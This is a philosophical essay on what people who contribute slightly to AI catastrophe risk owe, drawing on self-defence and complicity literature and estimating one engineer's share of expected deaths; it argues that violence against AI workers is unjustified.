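# What minor contributors to AI risk owe when they are not liable to defensive harm

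## Minor contributors to AI risk and liability to defensive harm

Minor contributors to AI risk are people who each add a little to the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Most philosophers of self-defence think a very small contribution to a threat isn't enough to make someone lose her right not to be harmed. That view doesn't settle whether she still has to quit, speak up or pay.

A minor contributor might be an engineer at a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. She belongs to a team of several hundred that trains the next model. She keeps the training run going by writing code that detects failing chips and restarts the work from the last saved copy. She didn't decide to build the model and she can't call it off. If she left, the company would probably fill her post. If the model one day contributes to a disaster, she will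 have made a real but very small contribution to it.

Many people are less directly involved with the model than she is. Recruiters, accountants and office managers keep the company running. Chip makers and cloud firms sell it computing power, investors fund it, and subscribers bring in a little revenue each month. All of them contribute to a collective threat, a danger of serious harm that many people's actions produce together. Each person's share is her portion of that threat.

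### Why some insiders take the risk seriously

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His worry was about future systems, and Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that he considers the current risk low.

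Similar figures had circulated for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction.

Others put the chance far lower, and some object to estimating it at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and that no field has a record of predicting one. Outsiders who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title take it for an expert measurement. The objection seems right, but it counts against a confident 0.1% as much as a confident 10%. Critics also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable rules.

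Even a contributor who rejects the 10% figure has reason to think about the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a lifting bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. With AI, he points out, the stakes are vastly greater, nobody has a reliable probability, and the companies have asked almost none of the people at risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He does not base a ban on this figure alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. But his own estimate of the present risk is far higher, in double-digit percentages.

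Someone can accept that the risk is serious without thinking the work is wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose view Häggström discusses, would not halt AI development over an extinction risk below 2%, because AI might also protect humanity from other disasters. Häggström replies that 2% can't be a separate allowance for every new model. He's right about the arithmetic, since at 2% per release the odds of surviving 35 releases are slightly worse than even.

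### What liability to defensive harm means

A person is liable to defensive harm when, through her own conduct, she has lost her right against a harm that someone needs to inflict to stop a threat. In the plainest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a man is trying to kill another out of jealousy, and the victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. If the victim throws it, he does not wrong the attacker, who has no permission to fight back and no claim to compensation afterwards.

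Saying that someone is liable to be harmed is a stronger claim than saying that the harm was worth it. For example, a bystander might steer a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills a workman. Many people think the bystander acts permissibly, because five lives outweigh one. But the workman did nothing to lose his right not to be killed, and the common intuition is that somebody owes compensation for his death.

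The philosopher Jeff McMahan sets four conditions for liability to lethal attack: there is a threat of wrongful harm to someone, the target is responsible for creating that threat, killing the target is necessary to avert it, and killing is a proportionate response. Victor Tadros lists these conditions in *Duty and Liability* (2012) and calls the responsibility condition too restrictive.

Necessity rules out killing an attacker when breaking his arm would reliably stop him. Proportionality rules out using a flamethrower against someone who is about to slap you, even if nothing else would prevent the slap. Responsibility causes the most difficulty because McMahan requires so little for it. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, he counts a person as responsible for an unjust threat when her voluntary action created it, even if she has a complete excuse, and sometimes even if she acted permissibly.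 Other philosophers require more, and some hold that only a blameworthy person can be liable.

Liability to defensive harm is different from blameworthiness and from liability to punishment. Suppose a careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control through no fault of her own, and the car is about to kill a pedestrian, who can save himself only by blowing it up with her inside. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to defensive harm, because she chose an activity she knew to be risky and someone has to bear the harm. But nobody would blame her, and no decent court would punish her.

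Suppose instead that the pedestrian jumps clear and breaks his wrist, and the car stops in a hedge. There is nothing left to defend against, so on McMahan's account the driver is no longer liable to defensive harm. Most people would still expect her at least to call an ambulance and wait with him, and many would expect her or her insurer to pay for the injury. If she had been aiming at him, she would also deserve blame and punishment, but she would still not be liable to defensive harm once the danger had passed.

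McMahan (2011) argues in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* that what a person deserves depends only on what she has done, while her liability also depends on what other people have done and what options they have, because liability arises only when somebody must suffer a harm and the question is who. He imagines a barely responsible man who will paralyse you unless you paralyse him, with no way of splitting the harm. McMahan thinks the man is liable to be paralysed, but that you would still have a reason to compensate him in part afterwards, since a fair division would have spared him some of the harm.

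### Why remote contributors are not legitimate targets

Philosophers developed their views on small contributions in debates about war. If a soldier can lose his right to life by contributing to an unjust war, then voters, taxpayers and factory workers on his side seem at risk of losing theirs too. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman 2020) collects the standard replies.

Cécile Fabre gives the most direct argument that minor contributors are not liable. She argues that taking part in a wrongful venture is not enough, and that each person's own contribution must "meet a threshold of causal significance". In her view, tightening screws on tank engines and testing how well desert uniforms absorb sweat fall below the threshold, while driving a truckload of munitions to an armoured division might meet it. She does not distinguish military supplies from food or medicine, because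 she looks at how much the person contributed. Beebee and Kaiserman think such examples are less secure than they look, since a screw-tightener's contribution depends on details like who else would have done the job. Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in degrees at all.

Beebee and Kaiserman quote McMahan's remark that an army medic's contribution is too remote to count as an act of war, but he makes that remark while discussing whether the rule of proportionality applies to the medic. He argues for sparing civilians later in the same article. How much harm is proportionate, he argues there, depends partly on how responsible the target is, and most civilians bear so little responsibility that a military attack on them would be wildly disproportionate. Attacking them would also do little to reduce the threat.

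In the later paper, McMahan considers the ordinary ways civilians contribute to war. A single vote almost never changes the result. Taxes are compulsory, only a small part of them goes to war, and paying them is justified because they also fund many good things. Failing to protest causes nothing. McMahan compares the risk most civilians impose to the risk a stranger faces from ordinary traffic, and the risk most soldiers impose to the risk the stranger faces from a driver trying to run him over. He also holds that a person cannot be liable to lethal attack if killing him would be ineffective, even if he culpably supported the war.

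Seth Lazar agrees that very few civilians are liable, but he doubts McMahan's argument for that conclusion. In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, Lazar (2010) notes that an American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 and at most 80 aircraft. Most of the crew make small, individually unnecessary contributions, much like those of taxpayers or of a maths teacher whose pupil becomes a gunner. A threshold for liability low enough to include the whole crew would also include the teacher, while one high enough to exclude the teacher would exclude many of the crew. Lazar thinks responsibility without blame is too weak a basis for killing anyone.

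Helen Frowe rejects the consensus. She thinks that many civilians on the unjust side lose their rights, and that they are protected mostly because it is hard to identify them or to attack them without killing innocent people nearby. Critics of the "too small" view use a case in which a man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 paid helpers each pour in a litre of water. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference. It still seems permissible for the victim to kill a helper if that is his only way to escape.

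In the bathtub case, the helpers take money to assist in a murder, and killing one of them saves the victim, whereas removing one engineer from a team of hundreds makes nobody safer. Legislators, courts and campaigners can also slow or stop AI development without injuring anyone. Attacking the engineer would therefore be both unnecessary and disproportionate, however one measures her share of the risk, so she and the other minor contributors are not legitimate targets.

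If minor contributors to AI risk are not liable to defensive harm, very little follows about what they owe. The arguments against attacking civilians in war are mostly that it is pointless and that the harm to them would be far out of proportion to their small contribution. Both can be true of someone who has done wrong. McMahan suggests that voters and taxpayers might be liable to the effects of economic sanctions, which are much less harmful than bombing. An AI engineer also lacks some of the taxpayer's excuses, because nobody compels her to work on AI and she has probably heard what people like Hubinger think of the risk.

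One of McMahan's arguments does help her. If paying taxes is justified by the good they do, her job may be justified in the same way, provided that AI's expected benefits outweigh its danger. Aaronson's 2% is one proposed threshold for when they do. If the benefits do outweigh the danger, it is much harder to see what she would have to make up for.

### What a minor contributor might owe

A forward-looking duty concerns what to do from now on, while a remedial duty is a duty to make up for what one has already done. A person can have one without the other. An engineer on her first morning at an AI company has added nothing to the risk, so she has nothing to repair, but she may already have reason to turn down a task. A retired engineer has no tasks left to turn down, but she still has several years of past work to answer for.

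Six duties are worth considering, and the first four look forward:

- Stopping, which for the engineer means leaving her job, and for others might mean selling shares, ending a supply contract or cancelling a subscription.
- Refusing particular tasks while staying, for example declining to help release a model before the safety tests are finished.
- Raising concerns internally, with a manager, a safety team or the board.
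- Warning publicly, by going to regulators, journalists or the public at large.
- Offsetting, which means reducing the risk by at least as much as she has added to it, perhaps through safety research or donations.
- Compensating the people she has helped to put in danger.

Offsetting counts as remedial here because how much she must offset depends on how much risk she has already added, even though she has yet to do the work. The duties also combine in different ways. Coxon stopped contributing and warned the public in the same week, while Hubinger gave much the same warning and kept his job.

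## Whether a small contribution creates a duty, and who may enforce it

Anyone who tells an AI engineer to quit, speak up or pay should be able to explain why the engineer owes more than a neighbour who sells insurance. Philosophers have offered several explanations, which support different duties and have different implications for how far other people may go to make the engineer comply.

### What everyone owes

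Someone who did not contribute to a danger can still have a duty to help. Frowe imagines a woman who sees a child drowning in a lake and could easily save him, but does nothing. The woman didn't cause the danger, but Frowe thinks she violated a duty to save the child. In Tadros's version, the rescuer will lose a finger if he enters the pond. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, supposes that the rescuer must accept the loss of a finger but need not give up a leg.

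Few people have made a sacrifice close to losing a finger to reduce the risk from AI. Those who think the risk is serious and could help reduce it, for example by giving money or pressing a legislator for regulation, probably have a duty to do more than they have done.

The engineer can usually do more about AI risk than her neighbour can. In *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, Christian Barry describes a cart rolling downhill towards a woman, Vicky. Alice watches from behind a high fence and can't help. Abel could press a button to raise a barrier in front of Vicky, but he doesn't. Frowe thinks mere bystanders can never be responsible for a threat. Barry agrees about Alice, but he argues that Abel is responsible for the threat's persisting and can become liable to defensive harm. The neighbour is mostly in Alice's position, while an engineer who notices that her team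 has skipped a safety test is in Abel's.

But an outside auditor who noticed the skipped test would be just as well placed to act. The duty to rescue explains why well-placed people owe more than others, but it gives no reason to treat contributors differently from anyone else who is equally well placed. The comparison with rescue is also loose, since one engineer's effort is much less likely to save anybody than wading into a pond to reach a drowning person.

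### Causing part of the threat

The philosopher Gerhard Øverland thought merely causing a threat adds to what a person owes, even if he is innocent. Suppose a gust of wind blows a man off a balcony towards a woman on the pavement. If the two can divide the harm, the man has to take a fair share of it, for example by twisting so that each of them breaks one wrist instead of her breaking both. If they can't divide it, he has to take a fair share of the risk, as if they had tossed a coin. A passer-by owes her less. Øverland also concluded that she may use more force against the falling man than against a passer-by.

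Frowe grades people similarly. In two more of Barry's examples, Dirk pushes the cart at Vicky, while Ollie only sits on the path and blocks her escape. Frowe thinks Dirk must bear more cost than Ollie to avoid threatening Vicky, and that Ollie must bear "non-trivial" but not high costs. An engineer's work can hurt people only through what managers, customers and the model do later, so the engineer seems closer to Ollie and might have to accept a pay cut, for example, but not bankruptcy.

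Frowe also allows excuses. A man who could avoid bruising a stranger's finger only by losing his own leg is not responsible for the bruise. An office manager whose family would have to leave the country if she resigned might have such an excuse, if her part in the threat is small enough.

Barry adds that responsibility can begin late. If Ollie sits down without knowing about the cart, he is not responsible at first. He becomes responsible if he later sees it coming, could easily move, and stays. Many people joined AI companies when a catastrophe seemed remote, and their position changed in the same way when they began to take the risk seriously.

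Making liability depend so heavily on causation has odd results, however. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* (2020), imagines six riflemen about to wrongfully execute a prisoner of war. Only two rifles hold real bullets, and none of the men knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and harming any one of the men would scare off the rest. If only people who cause a threat can be liable, he has to shoot one of the two men with bullets, even if he could save himself by lightly wounding one of the other four. Christie finds this unfair, because all six did the same thing. Similarly, if two engineers at an AI company do identical work on two models, and the company releases one and shelves the other, it's hard to believe that only one engineer has anything to answer for.

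Christie's example counts against the claim that only contributors can be liable. Øverland needs only the weaker claim that contributing adds to what a person owes, so both could be right. Øverland also has to decide what counts as a contribution. If any causal link counts, the barista who sells the engineer her coffee owes extra too.

### Taking a risk with other people's lives

Unlike the man on the balcony, the engineer chose what she is doing. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) argues that this matters even when the choice was reasonable. He calls the careful driver whose car goes out of control a "minimally responsible threatener", someone who bears some responsibility for a wrongful threat without being to blame for it. She knowingly took a small risk of killing someone because she wanted to go to the cinema. When her car threatens the pedestrian, Bazargan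 thinks it is fairer for the harm to fall on her than on the pedestrian.

Bazargan moves the driver to a poor village where cars hardly ever appear, to answer the objection that pedestrians also gamble by walking near roads. A villager who goes for a walk takes almost no risk of meeting a car, so only the driver is gambling. Much of the world's population is in the villager's position with respect to AI.

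On what Bazargan calls the simple account, anyone who is at all responsible for a lethal threat loses her right to life if nothing else will stop it. He considers this draconian. He argues instead, including in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (2014), that a person is liable to at most the harm she risks causing multiplied by her degree of responsibility. If the accident would do £100,000 worth of injury and the driver is 5% responsible, she is liable to lose up to £5,000 to prevent it. If a painful pinch would stop the car, she is liable only to the pinch. However, there is no agreed way to measure responsibility.

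Even when death exceeds the maximum harm the driver is liable to, Bazargan lets the pedestrian kill her if he has no other way to survive, because that is a lesser evil than letting her kill someone who is liable to nothing. *On Bazargan's "Hybrid Account" of the Permissibility of Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* argues that the lesser evil is enough to justify the killing, so Bazargan can drop his account of liability. Even if that is right about when the pedestrian may kill, the driver might still owe something for having taken the risk.

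Other philosophers deny that the driver is liable. Kimberly Ferzan points out that she behaved cautiously and admirably, and David Rodin is uncomfortable about holding her liable when she had met all her obligations. Anyone who judged careful driving permissible had already considered the chance of an accident, so it seems unfair to count that chance against her again.

Bazargan answers with the example of a walker who is badly injured in a remote place, through no fault of his own. He breaks into an empty cabin, bandages himself and calls for help. He acted rightly, but he still owes the owner for the window and the medical supplies. Bazargan's opponents could accept that the driver owes compensation afterwards while denying that anyone may harm her beforehand. On that view, an engineer who worked on AI in good faith might still owe compensation.

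McMahan and the philosopher Michael Otsuka defend the driver's liability by comparing her to a gambler, who can't complain when he leaves the casino with less money. Christie objects that a gambler knows what counts as losing. The driver knows that she might hit someone, but whether she would lose any rights by doing so is the point in dispute. This objection seems to defeat the casino comparison, but it doesn't defeat the simpler idea that the person who wanted to make a trip should bear its burdens.

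The driver counts as minimally responsible because the evidence supported her decision to drive. An engineer who finds Hubinger's 10% estimate plausible and stays for the salary can't claim that, and she presumably owes much more than the driver. An engineer who has looked honestly at the arguments and puts the risk near zero is much more like the driver.

### Taking part in a wrong

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for a wrong however little they did to cause it. One of his main examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 aircraft. As Peter Levine notes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the same number of people would have died if 999 aircraft had flown, so each airman could truthfully say that his going made no difference. Kutz holds them all accountable anyway, because each intentionally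 did his part in what they did together. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, he describes anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong as "accountable in some form" for it.

Levine, who knows Kutz and admires the book, would not accuse the airmen of homicide. He thinks they owe regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. Somebody at home in Iowa during the raid has no such connection to it. For an AI engineer, the counterpart would be to admit what she worked on, consider carefully whether to continue, and answer people who ask her about it. This costs little money, though some people would rather pay than do it.

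Employees often say that they had nothing to do with the larger project. Kutz considers an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that some end up in land mines. He also considers Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department for research with likely military uses. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of what the department is paying for.

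Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), thinks this reply relies too much on psychology, because some people are so good at rationalising that they can easily keep their own job separate from the larger project. She asks instead whether a person's description of their work is coherent, given their organisation's aims and rules. An engineer who restarts training runs after chips fail would probably do badly on this test if she said she only looks after computers, because the restarts have no purpose apart from the model. An accountant has a slightly better case, since she could do the same work for a shoe manufacturer.

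Customers are harder to classify. Levine mentions the drivers on the Washington Beltway, nearly all of whom speed. People die as a result, but the drivers have no joint project, and he leaves open whether each of them is complicit. People who pay for a chatbot are more like these drivers than like the bomber crews.

The legal philosopher John Gardner finds this idea puzzling. If the wrongdoing is out of my hands, he asks, how do my hands get dirty? One answer is that an unnecessary contribution can still have effects. An airman whose plane the raid didn't need may have dropped bombs that set houses on fire, and the engineer's code kept the training run going. Levine replies that Kutz accepts that people who directly cause a harm have something extra to account for, and treats complicity as an additional layer of accountability.

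A bigger problem for applying Kutz to AI is that the Dresden crews set out together to bomb the city, whereas nobody at an AI company is trying to cause a catastrophe. At most the engineer is taking part in something reckless, and whether it is reckless depends on how much everyone else stands to gain from the company taking the risk.

### If the work is justified

A contributor may accept all these arguments but deny that they apply to her, because she thinks advanced AI is worth the danger. Aaronson's 2% threshold is a version of this view. If the people at risk also stand to gain, through better medicine for example, then the better comparison is a village getting its first ambulance, not Bazargan's village. The ambulance may one day run somebody over, but it gives everyone there a better chance of living to old age, and hardly anyone would think the driver owed the villagers an apology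 for taking the job.

This reply is strong and would defeat most of the case for a duty if its factual premise were true. The premise must be that AI's benefits justify the risk of developing it at the present speed, not just that AI is better than no AI. If companies could get most of the benefits at a much lower risk by going more slowly, the benefits don't justify the present speed. The benefits also have to reach the people who bear the risk, and even then those people might object that nobody asked them.

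Other defenders of the work point to competition. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio describes their argument that China must not reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI builds better AI, before the United States does. He says each American company also believes it must get there before the others, because only it will use the technology morally. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks neither country nor any of the companies is prepared to build AI safely.

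His answer is a little too quick. Even if nobody is prepared, it could still be better for the least reckless company to be in front, and an engineer who makes that more likely would be reducing the risk. But everyone can easily use this argument, which counts against it. The companies can't all be the only responsible one, and every new entrant makes the others hurry. An engineer who relies on the argument needs some evidence that her own employer lowers the total risk, and having thoughtful colleagues isn't very good evidence.

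Even if the work is justified, contributors may still owe something, just as the walker in the cabin had to pay for the window he was justified in breaking. But he broke it for his own sake, and he would have owed nothing if he had broken it to put out a fire in the owner's kitchen. How much a justified contributor owes therefore depends partly on who the risk was meant to benefit, and AI companies take risks partly for the sake of their shareholders and staff.

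### Whether a duty brings liability with it

If minor contributors do owe something, Tadros's account of liability raises a problem, since he thinks people are liable to certain harms because they have enforceable duties. Imagine that a child is falling from a building and only her unconscious father's body could break her fall. If he were awake, he would have a duty to throw himself under her. Since he can't, it seems permissible for someone else to throw him there. Tadros concludes from such cases that when a person has an enforceable duty to bear a burden to protect others, and is unwilling or unable to do so, others may impose the burden on her.

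It would follow that an engineer who has a duty to help avert an AI catastrophe is liable to whatever burdens that duty would require her to bear. It would then be hard to hold that she owes something but has lost no rights.

Some duties aren't enforceable. A man may owe his brother an apology, but nobody may force him to give one, and a forced apology would be worth very little. The regret and self-scrutiny that Levine has in mind are like this. Denying that her duty is enforceable is a much less plausible way out if it is a duty to stop endangering other people, since police officers and safety inspectors enforce duties of that sort every day.

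Oliver challenges the link between duty and liability by arguing that an enforceable duty to bear a harm doesn't always give other people permission to inflict it. He imagines royal guards who promise to sacrifice themselves for the king but state that they do not consent to anyone else sacrificing them. When a villain rolls a boulder at the king, each guard has a duty to divert it into the guard room if he can, and others may use threats to make him do it. But if no guard can reach the boulder, nobody else may divert it onto them. Oliver admits that the example is contrived. It also depends on the terms of a promise that engineers have not made, so it does not protect them directly.

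He also argues that when someone is able to do her duty, others should first give her a fair opportunity to do it willingly. McMahan goes further and holds that her culpable refusal, rather than the duty itself, makes her liable. On either view, a contributor who has not yet had a realistic chance to work out what she owes and do it is not liable merely because she owes it.

Another way out is to accept Tadros's link and its implications. If someone must give up a finger but not a leg, then others may make him lose a finger at most. If an engineer must accept a pay cut or a change of job, then she is liable to lose some pay or the job, which is far less serious than being injured or killed. This seems the best answer to the puzzle, and it means that "not liable" is slightly too strong a description of minor contributors, who may well be liable to modest burdens such as the economic sanctions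 McMahan mentioned. How modest depends on how much anyone can demand of one person. Frowe's view adds a complication, because she thinks that a person who deliberately threatens others is liable to more than one who is merely careless.

The harm must also do some good. The father in Tadros's example has a duty to break his daughter's fall, but no duty to lie on the pavement if she is going to land somewhere else. Similarly, an engineer has no duty to suffer an injury that would prevent nothing, so there is no duty for anyone to enforce by injuring her. Bazargan builds this requirement into his definition of liability. It protects an engineer in a team of hundreds well, because removing her would not reduce the danger. It would protect an irreplaceable person less well, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

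### What other people may do

Anyone may criticize people for contributing to AI risk, because nobody has a right to others' good opinion of their work. Critics don't have to show that their criticism will reduce the risk, but they should get the facts right and distinguish an executive who sets the pace of the AI race from an office manager who books the meeting rooms.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller goes much further. He calls for moral stigma against the people who lead the AI industry, work in it, fund it, lobby for it or defend it on social media, including those who do safety work inside the companies. He argues that people direct moral judgement at other people, and that warnings of extinction sound insincere from anyone who won't condemn the individuals responsible. He wants them to face shame and ostracism first, after which they could redeem themselves by blowing the whistle and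 joining the opposition.

Some who share Miller's alarm would rather condemn the work than the people doing it, because someone who is told she is evil has less reason to change her mind gradually. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said, in reply to Miller's proposal, that he works there because he takes the risk seriously, and that the comparisons with Nazis in the discussion did not make him want to talk. Bengio declines to judge those who stay. He grants that they have real reasons, such as access to information and resources, and asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of the effort. He admits that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue his research.

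Miller is right that social disapproval can change what people do. But ostracism is a serious harm, and his version treats people almost equally even when their contributions differ enormously. It also treats an engineer who honestly believes that her work makes AI safer like one who has stopped caring. Disapproval seems fair when it depends on what a person knew and how much she could have done, and many minor contributors would then face fairly little of it.

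People may also refuse to deal with contributors. No one has to buy from a company or invest in it, and a university department may decline its money. A researcher may turn down a collaboration because of where the other person works. These refusals mostly withdraw benefits that people were free to withhold. They become harder to defend when many people coordinate to shut someone out of ordinary life, and a doctor would be wrong to refuse to treat an AI engineer.

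Where a duty is enforceable, the law is the right way to enforce it. A statute gives people notice of what they must do and a chance to comply, as Oliver's argument requires. It binds every company at once, so no company can excuse itself by saying that a worse rival will do the work instead. It can also impose modest burdens, such as fines, licence conditions or a ban on certain kinds of training. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports on an open letter that also calls for AI breaches to be made public. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) describes industry leaders who want regulation and a coordinated slowdown, and legislative efforts to suspend AI progress until the US has federal oversight.

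Bengio doubts that governments will act in time, but their slowness would not justify private force, because it does not make an attack on an engineer effective. The company would fill her post and restart the work from the last saved copy. In Christie's firing squad case, harming one man scares off the others, but Christie stipulates this effect, and the prisoner is about to die and has no other escape. Violence against AI staff would more likely discredit the people asking for regulation and make the work more secret.

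These facts also rule out a lesser-evil justification, because a harm that prevents nothing is an additional evil, however large the catastrophe the attacker has in mind.

The most permissive view comes from the ethics of war. Bazargan-Forward (2013), in *Complicitous Liability in War*, argues that everyone who enlists on an unjust side is liable to be killed, however little they contribute, because they are complicit in the war. Some philosophers reply that intending to take part, without causing anything, does not make a person liable to be killed. Even if Bazargan-Forward is right about soldiers, his argument concerns people who joined an armed force, and it requires that killing them be necessary to avert the threat from their side. An AI engineer has joined a company that might, through recklessness, contribute to a disaster that nobody there wants. An attacker would be staking her life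 on his own estimate of that risk, without her consent and with no way to check it, much as he accuses the company of doing.

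## Estimating one person's share of the risk

An engineer who accepts that she owes something for adding to AI risk needs a rough estimate of how much she has added, for example, to cancel out her contribution or to weigh it against her family's need for her salary. She can make this estimate in five steps, by naming the threat, choosing a comparison, dividing by the number of people involved, adjusting for the chance that someone else would do her work, and stating how uncertain the answer is. Two careful people can follow these steps and get answers that differ by a factor of hundreds, mostly because they choose different comparisons.

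### Two ways to measure a share

"AI risk" can mean anything from bad medical advice to human extinction, and an engineer may add a good deal to one danger and almost nothing to another. The example below considers only the death of everyone now alive, within the ten years Hubinger had in mind. It therefore understates the stakes for anyone who also counts smaller disasters or people not yet born.

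The usual unit of risk is expected deaths, the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they will. A 10% chance of killing 8.2 billion people comes to 820 million expected deaths. The unit is useful for comparing risks, but it isn't a forecast of how many people will die, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does.

The proportional method divides the whole threat among the people who produce it. Climate ethicists use a version that Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, states as a person's emissions divided by everyone's emissions, multiplied by the total harm. The philosopher John Nolt estimated the average American's share as the death or suffering of two future people, using the same method.

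The marginal method measures a person's contribution as the difference between the actual risk and the risk if she had not taken part. If someone equally good would take over her work the next day, her marginal contribution is close to zero, however important the work is. Barry and Øverland use this comparison against Nolt in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, pointing out that any one American could vanish without making two future people any safer.

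### A worked example

This example assumes a company with 5,000 employees who all contribute equally, a world population of 8.2 billion, and a 10% risk that AI kills everyone. These numbers are illustrative, and only the population has been measured.

| Step | Proportional method | Marginal method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the threat | 820 million expected deaths | 820 million expected deaths |
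| Choose the comparison | The company carries 20% of the risk: 164 million | The company's exit would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points: 8.2 million |
| Divide by 5,000 people | 32,800 | 1,640 |
| Adjust for replaceability | No adjustment | Others would do 95% of her work: 82 |

The answers differ 400-fold because the marginal method allows for replacement twice, once for the company and once for the employee. The company's one-fifth share of a 10% risk is two percentage points, but its exit would remove only a tenth of a point because its rivals would build much the same models, so its figure is 20 times smaller. If the employee quit, colleagues and new recruits would do 95% of what she does, which makes her figure 20 times smaller again. If nobody could replace either the company or the employee, both methods would give 32,800.

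Proportional shares suit a group that has to split a bill because, unlike marginal contributions, they always add up to the whole. If five companies each accounted for a fifth of a risk of ten percentage points, and the exit of any one of them would lower it by a tenth of a point, their marginal contributions would total half a point. The other nine and a half points would be assigned to nobody.

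The marginal figure is better for deciding what to do. Parfit (1984) shows why in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them, and four are already on their way. You could join them as a fifth, or save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If you join, your share of the rescue is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so by proportional reasoning you should join. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so the ten people would die unnecessarily.

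Proportional shares can also be too small. Suppose rescuing a hundred miners takes four people and you are one of the only four available, but you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is 25 lives, so if you compare shares you will leave, and the hundred miners will die. Parfit advises comparing what would happen if you did one thing with what would happen if you did the other. By that method, each of the four rescuers saves a hundred lives, so marginal contributions can add up to far more than the total number of lives saved.

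The engineer should therefore use 82, not 32,800, if she is comparing resignation with some other way of reducing the risk. But 82 depends on some doubtful simplifications. The 1,640 in the row above is an average, and losing one employee could affect the company's plans by more or less than a five-thousandth of what losing all of them would. Treating employees as equal gives an office administrator the same share as the chief scientist. Counting only employees also ignores suppliers, investors and customers. If they account for half of the company's part, an employee's proportional share falls to 16,400.

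An honest estimate of one person's share of the risk is a range. Suppose the company's exit would cut the risk by 0.01 to 1 percentage point, and others would take over 80% to 99% of the employee's work. Those ranges don't seem too wide, but they put her marginal contribution between about 2 and about 3,300 expected deaths.

The employee's marginal contribution to the risk could even be negative. Amodei argues that a careful company can leave the world safer than it would be without that company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If this effect were large enough for the company to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points overall, the employee would be preventing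 82 expected deaths, and would stop preventing them if she resigned. Her proportional share would still be 32,800 expected deaths.

Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. He may be right, but nobody has measured how well the strategy works or how much it accelerates the field, and it would be very awkward for him to conclude the opposite.

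### How much one company can change

A published estimate gives some idea of how much a whole company can do by itself. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that this delay of at least six weeks postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

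Amodei thinks the delay matters more than that. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right. Six weeks is a large part of a few months' lead, so the delay may hurt Anthropic a good deal commercially, but it does much less to postpone the danger, presumably because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals don't stop.

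Divided equally among 5,000 employees, two to three days of delay comes to 35 to 52 seconds each, which suggests that one resignation would not noticeably slow the field. But this estimate describes a pause in one activity, and a company that closed for good would change more. To convert seconds of delay into lives saved, the engineer would have to know how much safer each extra day of preparation makes the world, and estimates of that are as speculative as estimates of the risk itself.

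The same modelling suggests that a company's choice of which activity to restrict matters a lot. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if this rule lasted throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A few people who argued for such a rule inside the company may have had a larger marginal effect than most of their colleagues will have in their careers.

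### Whether one person makes any difference

An employee may object that her company has hundreds of people working towards a release date and will meet or miss it whether or not she is there. Her marginal contribution would then be zero, rather than 82 deaths or 35 seconds. If the morality of an act depends only on the difference it makes, as the philosopher Frank Jackson holds, she would have no reason to stop.

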